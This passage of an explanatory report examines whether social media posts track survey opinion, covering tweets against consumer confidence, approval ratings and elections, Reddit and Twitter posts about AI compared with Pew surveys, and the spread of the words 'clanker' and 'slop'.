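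For the new study, they took a random 500 "jobs" tweets a day from January 2008 to June 2014. Using the original settings on 2008 and 2009, they got a correlation of 0.65 with the Michigan index, close to the published 0.64. They suspected that junk had crowded out economic opinions in later years, so they wrote software to sort the tweets into five kinds. On average, only 8% were about news or politics, while 28% were about the writer's own job, 27% were job advertisements, 24% were mostly links to articles and lists, and 12% were irrelevant, including tweets about Steve Jobs and the television series *Dirty Jobs*.

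If the original link had reflected economic opinion, the tweets about politics and people's own jobs should have matched the survey best. Over 2008 and 2009, the tweets about politics correlated with the survey at 0.17 and those about jobs at −0.23, while the advertisements reached 0.71. The irrelevant tweets correlated at 0.42 in one of the paper's tables and 0.19 in another, both higher than for politics. The advertisements' correlation fell from 0.71 to −0.24 when the researchers changed the formula for the daily score, which weakens the case that advertisements might track confidence because employers post more cheerful ones when they are hiring.

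That change was to subtract the number of negative tweets from the number of positive ones and divide by the total. The correlation for all "jobs" tweets then fell from 0.65 to 0.00. The two formulas can give different results because a ratio is very sensitive to the number of negative tweets when there are few of them. Suppose 300 of a day's 500 tweets are positive and 100 are negative, and the next day the negative ones fall to 50. The ratio doubles from 3 to 6, while the difference as a share of all tweets rises only from 0.4 to 0.5. Economic theory gives no reason to prefer either formula.

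The correlation also depended on the software. Vader, a program designed for social media, gave 0.54 for the same two years, while TextBlob, trained on film reviews, gave 0.18.

Conrad and colleagues also measured comovement, the share of periods in which two series move in the same direction. Daily and weekly comovement were close to the 50% expected by chance. Monthly comovement reached 70%, but two years contain only 23 month-to-month changes, so this was 16 matches out of 23. Chance alone would produce at least 16 matches about once in 21 tries. When the researchers started each month on the 2nd instead of the 1st, the matches fell to 14, and chance would produce at least that many about once in five tries.

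The yearly correlations with the Michigan index show that the link had never been steady:

| Scoring method | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014, to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word list | 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Vader | −0.18 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| TextBlob | −0.45 | 0.39 | −0.44 | 0.37 | 0.23 | −0.21 | 0.07 |

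If Twitter had gradually filled with junk or its users had gradually changed, the figures should have declined steadily. But by two of the three methods they were already near zero or negative in 2010, and they recovered in 2011. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence that the original relationship was more than chance, and that their own earlier extension of it was probably chance too.

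### Why smoothed series correlate so easily

A correlation of 0.64 over two years of daily data sounds unlikely to be an accident, and it would be if the days were independent. But two successive values of a 30-day average share 29 of their 30 days. Two years of such averages contain only about 24 separate months of information, and consumer confidence in one month is usually close to what it was the month before. A common approximation for the number of independent readings is:

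effective *n* ≈ *n* × (1 − *r*₁*r*₂) ÷ (1 + *r*₁*r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations of each series with its own previous value. If both are 0.8, a plausible value chosen for illustration, 24 monthly readings carry about as much information as 5 independent ones. With 24 independent readings, two unrelated series have a correlation stronger than 0.40, positive or negative, only one time in 20. With 5, that threshold rises to about 0.88, so a correlation of 0.64 would not be unusual for unrelated series.

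Shared trends are a further problem, because any two measures that fell during 2008 and recovered during 2009 will correlate over those years, whatever the cause.

The analyst's freedom to choose *k* and *L* inflates the result further, because the best of many correlations is always at least as high as one fixed in advance. When Conrad and colleagues averaged over more days and gave the tweets a longer lead, the correlation kept rising, and it was highest near the limits they had set, at 100 days for each. They could think of no reason for tweets to lead public opinion by three months, and expected any real lead to be only days.

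Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, measured how much the choice of *k* and *L* affects the correlation. They compared the tone of tweets containing "Trump" with approval of the president from January 2017 to August 2019. They tried 2,745 combinations, with *k* from 1 to 45 days of averaging and *L* from 30 days before the polls to 30 days after. The highest correlation was 0.516, with the maximum 45 days of averaging and the tweets 30 days behind the polls.

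Ferg and colleagues then repeated the whole search with 497 ordinary words and symbols taken from random tweets. They called these placebos because none had any obvious connection with presidential approval. Twenty-three of them did better than "Trump", including "enough", "walk" and "17". That is 4.6%, just under the conventional one-in-20 threshold for a significant result, but the share was mostly between 5% and 10% when they ended the data at other dates from mid-2018 onwards. At best, the tweets contained a very weak signal. They also point to Dutch research in which messages containing the Dutch words for "the" and "a" matched consumer confidence as closely as messages about the economy did.

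Surveys on AI are even easier to match by chance because there are so few of them. An invented series that is 0 for Pew's first two surveys and 1 for the other four correlates at 0.99 with the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI. Anything that was low before ChatGPT's release and stayed high afterwards would correlate about as strongly, so a high correlation between posts about AI and Pew's overall figure would be very weak evidence that the posts measured concern.

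### Could the match be real but temporary?

Correlations between tweets and surveys may also have causes other than chance. Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, considered what leads people to post on Twitter and predicted which survey questions tweets should match. As they expected, "jobs" tweets most closely matched answers about how the national economy had recently changed. They matched answers about people's own finances or the present state of the economy less well. This makes sense if people tweet largely in reaction to the news, which is mostly about the country and about change. The match didn't depend on how closely Twitter users resembled the population. It came and went over time, and seemed to appear when the economy was volatile.

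The volatility account explains why a relationship could be strong in some years and absent in others, but it doesn't easily explain 2008, when the financial system nearly collapsed. Conrad and colleagues found that the correlation between "jobs" tweets and the question about the country's coming year was only 0.18 in 2008, then 0.84 in 2009. The comparison isn't decisive, because that question is about the future and the researchers fixed the lead at 50 days. Even if the volatility account is right, it is of limited help to someone who wants to replace a survey with tweets, because they would need other evidence that the conditions for a reliable signal hold.

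Presidential approval should be easier to track, because tweets and poll answers at least concern the same politician. *Who's Tweeting About the President?* (Pasek, McClain and colleagues, 2020) compared 120 million tweets mentioning Obama with answers from 286,630 people whom Gallup interviewed between January 2009 and September 2014. After smoothing, the two series correlated at 0.67. Within single years, the average correlation was 0.18, and it was negative in 28% of the one-year periods. Removing the long-run trend also left a correlation of 0.18. Presidents usually lose popularity in office, and tweets about Obama grew more negative over the same years, so most of the apparent agreement came from a shared downward trend.

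The tone of tweets about a president can also diverge from his approval on particular days. The tone of tweets about Obama peaked on the day he received the Nobel Peace Prize. It plunged when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported that explosions had injured him. Neither event is much evidence of how well Americans thought he was doing his job.

Pasek and colleagues got a much higher correlation, 0.90, by combining the approval ratings of selected groups of Gallup's respondents, and it was still 0.63 after they removed the trend. But the software chose from 828 groups, and those it weighted most heavily included Republicans without a high school diploma and people with postgraduate education earning $36,000 to $48,000. The groups were fairly stable when the researchers resampled the dates, but the researchers did not test them on data from outside the period,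 so the combination may have fitted chance patterns in those years.

Following the same people over time produced a clearer signal. Ferg and colleagues identified 489 Democrats and 996 Republicans who tweeted about politics and tracked them through the 2016 election. They tweeted most on election day and in the days after the election and the presidential debates. Democrats' tweets were generally more positive than Republicans' before the vote and less positive afterwards. The change was immediate but smaller than the researchers had expected, given how important the election was and how committed these people were. Tweets are therefore better at showing when something happens than at measuring the level of opinion between events.

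### Election forecasts

An election is a harder test than a poll because the true result is public. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues studied more than 100,000 tweets that mentioned German parties or politicians before the federal election of September 2009. Each party's share of mentions differed from its share of the vote by an average of 1.65 percentage points, close to the error of the polls. In a journal version, *Election Forecasts With Twitter*, they repeated the claim that the number of mentions alone accurately reflected the result.

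Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, showed that the finding depended on arbitrary choices. Tumasjan and colleagues had counted only the parties already in parliament. When Jungherr and colleagues counted every party that had stood, the Pirate Party, a small party concerned with internet freedom that won no seats, had the most mentions. The error also changed with the dates of collection, and Tumasjan and colleagues had stopped collecting about a week before the vote. Mentions show which parties Twitter users talk about, and supporters of an internet party could be expected to talk there a lot.

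Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Limits of Electoral Predictions using Twitter*, tried the counting method and the word-list method on six American Senate races from 2010. For the word lists, they treated criticism of one candidate as support for the other:

share of candidate A = (positive A + negative B) ÷ (positive A + negative A + positive B + negative B)

If there are 300 positive and 200 negative tweets about A, and 250 positive and 250 negative tweets about B, A's predicted share is the 300 positive tweets about A plus the 250 negative tweets about B, divided by all 1,000 tweets, or 55%.

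Each method picked three of the six winners, as many as random guessing would be expected to get. The average error was 17.1 points for counting and 7.6 for the word lists, compared with 2 or 3 for professional polls. In Kentucky, counting correctly picked Rand Paul but gave him 95% of the vote, when he actually won 56%. Sitting senators ran in three of the races and won all three, so picking the incumbent would have been right in each of those races.

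In Massachusetts, the word lists came within about a point of the result, even though they were poor at classifying individual tweets. When the researchers labelled 2,259 tweets by hand, the word lists were only slightly better than random guessing at identifying which side each one took. Counts of mentions in the same race depended heavily on the dates. In the six days before the vote, the Democrat, Martha Coakley, had 54% of the mentions, which pointed to a win for her. Scott Brown won, and in the next ten hours he had 70% of the mentions. Over the whole period he had 53%, close to his 52% of the vote, so anyone who had counted all the tweets could have reported a success.

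Gayo-Avello (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data*, found that no study to date had published a forecast before the election. They all explained afterward how someone could have predicted the result. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, from that review and from the Senate study.

| Election | Counting mentions | Scoring tone |
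|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 | Not tried | 13.1 |
| German parliament, 2009 | 1.7 | Not tried |
| Six US Senate races, 2010 | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| Irish parliament, 2011 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Singaporean parliament, 2011 | 5.2 | Not tried |
| French president, second round, 2012 | Not tried | 3.3 |
| French parliament, first round, 2012 | Not tried | 2.4 |

Several of these errors are as small as a poll's, but they are not directly comparable, because when many parties split the vote, each share is small and leaves less room for error than in a two-way race. Researchers also tend to publish successes and shelve failures, so the table probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Small errors also don't show that tweets add anything to what forecasters already know. Gayo-Avello covers one study of the 2010 American elections in which a model with no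 Twitter data picked 81.5% of the winners, and adding the candidates' own tweets raised this to 83.8%.

Twitter users were younger than voters, and Pasek and Dailey, in *Why Don't Tweets Consistently Track Elections?*, examined demographic differences as one possible reason tweets failed to follow the 2008 race. But according to Conrad and colleagues, attempts to make survey respondents resemble Twitter's users had not improved the match between tweets and surveys. Twitter's bias may also vary. When Pew compared reactions on Twitter with polls on several political subjects, Twitter leaned more liberal than the public on some and more conservative on others. A shifting bias would not cancel out in comparisons over time.

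### Job losses and better classifiers

Tweets have done better at tracking what has happened to people. In *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*, Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014) counted phrases such as "lost my job" and combined them into an index of job losses. They compared it with new claims for unemployment insurance, which the US government publishes weekly. The index predicted 15% to 20% of the variance in professional forecasters' errors, so it contained information they had missed. This is a far stricter test than a correlation. But in mid-2014 the index and the claims began to diverge, and Conrad and colleagues reported that the two had not returned to their earlier agreement. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches, also failed after early success.

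Job loss is easier to track through tweets than opinion is. If Dana, the receptionist in Ohio, tweeted about losing her job, her tweet and her unemployment claim would refer to the same event. But you couldn't tell from her tweet complaining about a chatbot how she would describe her balance of concern and excitement about AI to Pew.

Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, tested whether modern language software could fix the method. They trained a classifier on 8,838 hand-labelled tweets to recognise people disclosing that they were out of work. It found 76.5% of such disclosures, compared with 29.3% for a list of 75 phrases, and about 93% of the tweets flagged by each method were correct. The classifier found more because it recognised misspellings and slang, such as "needa job", that a list is unlikely to include. The researchers also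 reweighted the users by estimated age, sex and location to match the population.

They then forecast weekly claims from 2020 to 2022, using a baseline that already included past claims and the consensus of professional forecasters. Adding the phrase list cut the baseline's error by 28.5% on average, and adding the classifier cut it by 54.3%. The classifier beat the consensus in each of the three years, but its value was clearest early in the pandemic. Claims jumped to 2.9 million in the week ending 21 March 2020. Two days before that week ended, the baseline predicted about 327,000, the phrase list 2.32 million and the classifier 2.66 million.

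Better software has therefore changed the result for job losses, but the evidence for opinion is more mixed. Scoring tweets with Vader and TextBlob did not steady the link between "jobs" tweets and consumer confidence. However, Lehrer, Xie and Zeng (2021), in *Does High Frequency Social Media Data Improve Forecasts*, used deep learning to score the tone of tweets hour by hour and found that it greatly improved forecasts of a consumer confidence index, whichever forecasting method they used. They tested the forecasts on data they had not used to fit the models, which guards against accidental matches better than a correlation over the whole period does. The gain may still not last, since O'Connor and colleagues' tweets were also useful for forecasting from mid-2009 after being nearly useless the year before.

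Lee and colleagues' success would be difficult to repeat for attitudes to AI. An official count corrected their forecasts every week, so a change in how people tweeted could not make them very inaccurate for long. Pew asks its question on AI only once a year. The researchers also had the public tweets of 31.5 million users, and Twitter, now called X, has sharply restricted access to its data since 2023. They suggest using the same approach on platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Bluesky, but each would need its own test against a benchmark.

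## Do posts about AI agree with surveys about AI?

Posts and surveys about AI usually disagree, and the size of the disagreement depends on which posts researchers collect. In Reddit's AI forums, posts expressing trust in generative AI outnumbered those expressing distrust during years when many more Americans told Pew they were concerned about AI than excited. Early tweets about ChatGPT also leaned favourable, but other collections of posts lean the opposite way.

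### How researchers turn posts into a measure

Most recent studies follow much the same procedure. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues reviewed about 90 Reddit forums and chose 39 that dealt with language models, their developers or AI in general. Users wrote 1,944,899 posts there between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and June 2025. The researchers kept posts containing at least one term from a list they had compiled, then dropped those that were deleted, had no text or had fewer than five words. That left 230,576 posts, about 12% of the total.

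Keyword lists miss relevant posts and let in irrelevant ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied forums that exist to support, oppose or debate AI. They read a sample of the posts and found that a keyword search would have kept fewer than a third, presumably because people in a forum about AI don't need to keep naming it. For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) used 18 search terms to collect 595,403 posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, but only about a quarter discussed AI's effects on society. Much of the rest was product news, tutorials and marketing.

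Dropping posts without text also affects some forums more than others. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used similar cleaning rules, which kept 37% of posts from the main ChatGPT forum but under 10% from one openly hostile forum, probably because its members mostly share images and links.

The next step is human labelling. Pessianzadeh and colleagues paid people to read 2,690 posts and decide whether each expressed trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. Five people read each post. Researchers often summarise how well such readers agree with a statistic called kappa:

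kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.42, which is moderate. The researchers discarded posts on which fewer than three of the five readers agreed, leaving 2,227. Even on those, two readers picked at random agreed only about 60% of the time.

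They then tested software against the human labels and chose GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, to label the whole collection. In the test, it correctly identified 91% of the posts expressing distrust and 80% of those expressing trust, but only 15% of those expressing both. These scores probably overstate its accuracy, because the test left out the posts that the human readers disagreed about most.

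Software that is right about most posts can still get the total wrong. Its recall is the fraction of relevant posts that it finds, and its precision is the fraction of the posts it flags that really are relevant. Together they determine the result:

measured share = true share × recall ÷ precision

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight language models on the same 766 posts, of which human readers had marked 14.6% as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. GPT-5-mini found 98% of the toxic posts, but only half of its flags were correct, so it would have given a toxic share of about 29%. GLM-4-32B found 38% of the toxic posts, and 73% of its flags were correct, which would have given a share of about 8%. The researchers chose GPT-5.4-mini, which would have given about 16%. Switching models partway through a time series could therefore produce a large apparent shift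 in opinion even if nobody's opinion had changed.

The last step is to add up the labels, usually as a share of each month's posts. Each person answers a survey once, but here each post counts once, so someone who posts every day has 30 times the weight of someone who posts once a month.

### Trust on Reddit and concern in surveys

GPT-5.1 labelled 31% of the Reddit posts as expressing trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both. In most months, the trust share was between 30% and 35% and the distrust share between 20% and 30%. Trust rose a little in mid-2023, after the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2. Distrust rose around OpenAI's developer conference that November.

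The survey results for the same period are very different. Pew recorded a jump in concern between December 2022 and August 2023, while trust on Reddit was rising slightly towards the end of those eight months. Neither source changed much over the next two years, but that is weak evidence that one tracks the other.

Even trust's 5-point lead on Reddit is not good evidence that people in these forums trust AI more than they distrust it, because distrust led by 44% to 36% among the 2,227 posts with human labels. Errors by GPT-5.1 are unlikely to explain the reversal, since it slightly undercounted trust and overcounted distrust on those posts. The two sets of posts seem to have differed in their make-up, as only 17% of the human-labelled posts expressed neither attitude, compared with 41% of the whole collection.

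Drexel University's news release *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* presents the study as a sign that the public is divided over how far to trust AI. But Pessianzadeh and colleagues write that their findings reflect particular online communities, and that Reddit's users are younger and more engaged with technology than the general population.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) found more hostility than approval in an overlapping set of Reddit forums. The researchers collected 668,063 posts from 20 forums about AI companies and their chatbots, from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to find posts that named a particular AI system and to classify the writer's attitude to it. The table shows their results, in percentages, alongside those from the other collections and two of Pew's readings.

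| Source | Period | Favourable | Neutral or mixed | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about ChatGPT | Nov 2022 – Feb 2023 | 31 | 51 | 18 |
| Reddit, trust in generative AI | Nov 2022 – June 2025 | 31 | 43 | 26 |
| Reddit, attitude to a named AI system | Oct 2022 – Dec 2025 | 20 | 42 | 38 |
| Pew, excited or concerned | Dec 2022 | 15 | 46 | 38 |
| Pew, excited or concerned | June 2025 | 10 | 38 | 50 |

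The posts about named systems almost match Pew's result for December 2022, but only by coincidence, since they cover three years and mostly concern how well a product works. Trends are a better test, and although both sources became more negative, they did so at different times. In posts about OpenAI's systems, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while Pew's figure rose from 38% to 50%. The trend line that Rahimzadeh and colleagues fitted rises by 0.116 points a week, or about 4 points over the eight months in which Pew's figure jumped by 14. It rises by about another 14 points from then until the end of 2025, a period in which Pew's figure was flat.

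Posts about Anthropic's systems, by contrast, became more favorable. Their negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the positive share rose from about 20% to 35%. An analyst who followed only posts about OpenAI would therefore conclude that people were turning against AI, while posts about Anthropic would suggest the opposite.

In China, posts and surveys are harder to compare because they cover different periods. Lai and colleagues found no systematic shift in stance on Weibo between January 2023 and August 2024 after holding the mix of search terms and topics constant. That adjustment mattered because a burst of posts about deepfakes in late August 2024 changed what the search terms returned. Their survey of 934 people took place in December 2025 and measured different things, such as whether AI tools seemed capable or caring, so it can't confirm that opinion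 was steady in the earlier period. The researchers also treat posts as a record of public discussion, not of individuals' trust.

### The first weeks of ChatGPT

Researchers studied early reactions to ChatGPT mainly on Twitter. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected 3,793,601 tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between its release and 1 February 2023. Several standard sentiment programs agreed poorly with human judgements, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to classify each tweet as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards ChatGPT and its impact. The model matched a human reader on 87% of a fresh sample of 500 tweets, with a kappa of 0.78.

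The tweets were 51.0% neutral and 30.6% positive, which leaves about 18% negative. Rauchfleisch and colleagues review a series of earlier studies, including Leiter and colleagues' *ChatGPT: A meta-analysis after 2.5 months*, and report that these also found tweets to be generally positive or neutral in the months after ChatGPT's release. Leiter and colleagues found that tweets in other languages were more negative than those in English.

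Pew's December 2022 survey took place during these weeks. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by about 5 to 3, but in the survey, about five Americans were more concerned than excited about AI for every two who were more excited than concerned. The comparison isn't exact, because only about a quarter of the tweets came from users in the United States.

The favourable tweets cover only the first six or seven weeks between the two Pew surveys that show the largest rise in concern, so concern may not have begun to climb until after February. The tweets also did not indicate how large the rise would be. Attitudes changed outside the United States too. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) describes a Swiss survey, run in 2022 and again in 2023, which found that acceptance of AI had fallen and that people wanted more human control over it.

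Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that Twitter became more critical as the weeks passed, and they attribute this to newcomers. They estimated the occupations of 493,946 users from their profiles and linked them to an American database of the skills each job requires. People in jobs that need programming skills joined the discussion earlier, while those in jobs that need writing skills joined later and were less positive. Each extra unit of writing skill was associated with about 10% lower odds of a tweet being positive rather than neutral. On 10 December 2022, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors responded angrily.

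The researchers conclude that the discussion became more negative because warier people joined it, and that early users had not changed their minds. Their data support the first claim better than the second. They compared early and late joiners using each person's average stance. To show that early users hadn't changed their minds, they would have needed to compare those users' first tweets with their later ones.

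Pew's figures can't have risen for the same reason, because Pew weights every survey to match the same adult population. If its measure moved by 14 points, people's answers must have changed. Both sources could still reflect the same process. Someone who had barely thought about AI in December 2022 might have told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, and tweeted nothing about it. By the summer, after hearing a lot about ChatGPT, the same person might have become more concerned than excited and started tweeting about AI. Their answer to Pew would have changed, and the Twitter data would include a new critic.

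### What people are judging when they post

People who post about AI are often judging whether a product works, whereas Pew asks about the growing use of AI in daily life. In one post that annotators labelled as trust, a user enjoyed having ChatGPT explain technical matters as if advising a medieval noble. One labelled as distrust complained that GPT-4 had become slow and kept returning errors. Pessianzadeh and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and other models to classify posts. The models identified a judgement about competence in about 95% of posts expressing trust, and one about integrity in 11%. They were poor at recognising integrity, so the 11% figure is rough, but the difference is too large to be mostly error.

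If Dana, the receptionist in Ohio, posts that ChatGPT is down again and she has twelve letters to write, a classifier would probably label the post as distrust. The post is also a sign of how much she relies on the chatbot, and it doesn't indicate whether she thinks AI is bad for the country.

Events like this can change the measure substantially. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and posts about the company's systems in Rahimzadeh and colleagues' data rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 in an equal period after it. The negative share rose by 16 points and the positive share fell by 8. Much of the anger came from people who wanted to use R1 but met errors and downtime, so the model's popularity led to more negative posts. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10 points, partly because users were attached to the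 older model and wanted it back.

AI's supporters can also use hostile language. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that 35.6% of posts in pro-AI forums were toxic, and that two-thirds of these attacked people who oppose AI. A program that scored only tone would count these toxic posts as negative, although most of the people who wrote them presumably like AI.

### Who posts, and where researchers can look

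The choice of forum can determine the result. In Reddit forums about school, 66% of 3,789 posts about generative AI expressed negative emotion, and over half raised cheating or academic integrity, according to *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026). Teachers and students who post there joined a forum about school, not AI, and are discussing something that has disrupted their work.

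Pessianzadeh and colleagues saw a similar difference within the AI forums when they used a language model to classify who was speaking in each post. Trust was more common than distrust in posts by software developers, academics and business leaders, while distrust was more common in posts classified as coming from the general public. The posts closest to a survey's population therefore leaned the same way as the surveys. But the largest group in the data was people who describe themselves as users of AI, and their posts were split about evenly between trust and distrust.

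Researchers also study the platforms whose data they can get. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected their tweets through Twitter's service for academics, before the company restricted access in 2023. Many researchers have since turned to Reddit, using either public archives or Reddit's official research programme, which supplied the data for *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026). Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter, has always offered open access to its data. Its users mostly share centre-left news sources, and rivals to X such as Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon are each used for news by at most 2% of people worldwide, according to *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025).

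Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, followed groups of Bluesky users from January 2025 to August 2026. They found the groups through "starter packs", which are lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers. The group drawn from lists of artists who reject AI had 2,398 members, and the group drawn from lists of artists who use it had 277. Few of the activists for or against AI appeared in any other group. The group sizes depend on which lists people had made, so they don't measure how many artists reject AI, but a sample of Bluesky users drawn this way would include far more artists who oppose AI than artists who use it.

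Huynh and colleagues measured how much people posted, not what stance they took. For four of the five AI model families they tracked, posting came in short bursts, mostly around releases. Posting about the fifth, Anthropic's Claude, rose in early 2026 and stayed high. An average over all posts therefore gives extra weight to launch weeks, when people talk most about the new product.

No study yet seems to have compared X, Bluesky, Reddit and TikTok on the same question about AI over the same months. The closest is *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared how news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit discussed the use of language models in health. It covered 21,773 items from December 2022 to December 2024. The discussion was generally positive and became more so. Posts on TikTok and Reddit varied more in tone than the professional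 sources and discussed risks less.

Survey respondents are relatively hopeful about this subject too. Annenberg found that far more Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research than a negative one. Posts and surveys may therefore agree better on a narrow subject than on AI as a whole. Pew's measure of concern rose by 13 points over roughly the same two years in which these items became more positive, so discussion of health can't be used to measure opinion on AI in general.

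Ranking systems may widen the gap between posts and surveys, but the evidence on AI is thin. Sam Ogborn, a content creator and marketing strategist, told Axios for *The AI perception bubble* that people who become more anti-AI keep seeing more anti-AI content. None of these studies tested that claim. The Reddit studies count posts, not views, so ranking could affect their results only indirectly, by changing what people see and reply to.

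Machine-written posts add further uncertainty. Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have written some of the posts they studied and that they had no reliable way to identify them. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) compared human and machine-written posts in the style of Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit, and found differences in emotional expression and toxicity that varied by platform. If the share of machine-written posts grows, the measured tone could change even if people's opinions do not.

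### Are AI's critics a loud minority?

In *Dream Machine*, a book on AI in the creative industries, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) describe the online backlash as coming from a loud minority and cite polls from several countries. They also compare the 88% of people answering a British government copyright consultation through its website who wanted AI companies to license the work they use with the 86% of 16,000 creators in an eight-country Adobe survey who said they use generative AI. These figures do not show that critics are few, because an illustrator can use AI tools and still want payment when companies train them on her drawings.

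American probability surveys contradict the claim if it means that few people share the critics' view. In 2026, both Pew and Gallup found far more adults negative about AI than positive. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026 found only 21% in favour of data centres in their own area. Among people with jobs, 41% overall and 32% of Republicans were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

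Calling AI's online critics a loud minority is more accurate as a claim about how strongly they feel. Relatively few Americans call AI "extremely bad" for society, and about half of Gallup's respondents chose the middle answer. People who post angrily about AI are a small group, and their posts exaggerate how strongly most Americans feel. But their posts match the direction of public opinion, unlike those of the early enthusiasts on Twitter. The 9% of Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI fit the description of a loud minority better, at least in forums about AI products.

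Woodbridge and O'Hare's conclusion may fit other countries better, since most people in the Ipsos survey of 30 countries saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products.

*The AI perception bubble*, from Axios, argues that people who work in communications underestimate public scepticism about AI because their colleagues use it so much. It cites a survey in which 80% of public relations professionals said they use generative AI at work, and another in which half of American consumers preferred brands that don't use it in their advertising and other messages to customers.

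Some of the hostility to AI on a platform may reflect its users' age, which makes it harder to judge how unusual online critics are. Reddit's users are younger than the general population, and negative views of AI have lately grown fastest among young Americans. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 told Gallup they felt hopeful about AI.

The growth of the online conflict over AI is a poorer guide to how many people are worried. In forums that support, oppose or debate AI, the number of posts that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues kept rose 38-fold, from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, while Pew's overall measure of concern was flat for most of that time. More people were arguing about AI, or the same people were arguing more often. The share of toxic posts in these forums changed little after 2024, even in March 2025, when a new OpenAI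 image generator prompted a dispute over pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli and posting more than doubled.

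## What does the spread of words such as "clanker" and "slop" reveal?

A new insult is easier to track than the tone of whole posts, because a program can count the word without classifying the writer's opinion. But because the count ignores opinion, it is weak evidence of how many people share the hostility behind the word. "Clanker" became popular on social media in July 2025, about two years after Americans' concern about AI jumped.

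### From Star Wars to the Senate

Axios' *Clankers*, published on 6 August 2025, traces "clanker" to the 2005 video game *Star Wars: Republic Commando*. A character in *The Clone Wars* (2008) also used it to taunt enemy robots. The word circulated among Star Wars fans until July 2025, when people on X began applying it to the automated agents that answer companies' phones. One post about a "clanker" answering a customer service call drew more than 200,000 likes.

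On 29 July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, and Jim Justice, a Republican from West Virginia, introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would deny federal grants to companies that move call centres abroad, make agents disclose where they are, and require companies to tell callers when they are talking to an AI system. The next day Gallego promoted the bill on X, promising in a post reproduced by IBTimes UK that people wouldn't have to talk to a "clanker" if they didn't want to. The formal press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego used the term "AI bot" instead.

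Gallego evidently expected people on X to understand "clanker" only weeks after it became popular, but the word was too informal for an official document. He used it to advertise a bill that already existed, much of which dealt with jobs moving overseas, so the episode doesn't show that anger at "clankers" produced the bill.

The use of "clanker" in 2026 is harder to track because nobody seems to have published a count for the year. Journalists were still using the word in October. Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur*, reported that Anthropic had forbidden users from being cruel to its models repeatedly and for no purpose. The headline's joke works only if readers of Gizmodo, a technology news site, know the word and don't already regard it as a slur. This is some evidence that the word has lasted among people who follow technology news, but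 it doesn't show how many people still say it.

### "Slop" and the dictionaries

*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces "slop" to about 1400, when it meant waste. It later came to mean animal feed. In the 2010s, users of the anonymous forum 4chan applied the word to lazy, formulaic films and other entertainment, and the earliest such post Li and Banks found is from February 2010. After image generators such as Midjourney appeared, people began using it for AI-generated pictures, then for text, music and video.

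Dictionaries then began to recognize "slop". It lost to "brain rot" in Oxford's choice of word of the year for 2024 (Willison, 2025, *2025 Word of the Year*). On 24 June 2025, Cambridge Dictionary added a definition covering low-quality online content, especially when made by AI. Merriam-Webster, an American dictionary publisher, made "slop" its word of the year that December. Its president, Greg Barlow, called it "such an illustrative word" in an interview (Furman, 2025, *Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025 is AI 'slop'*).

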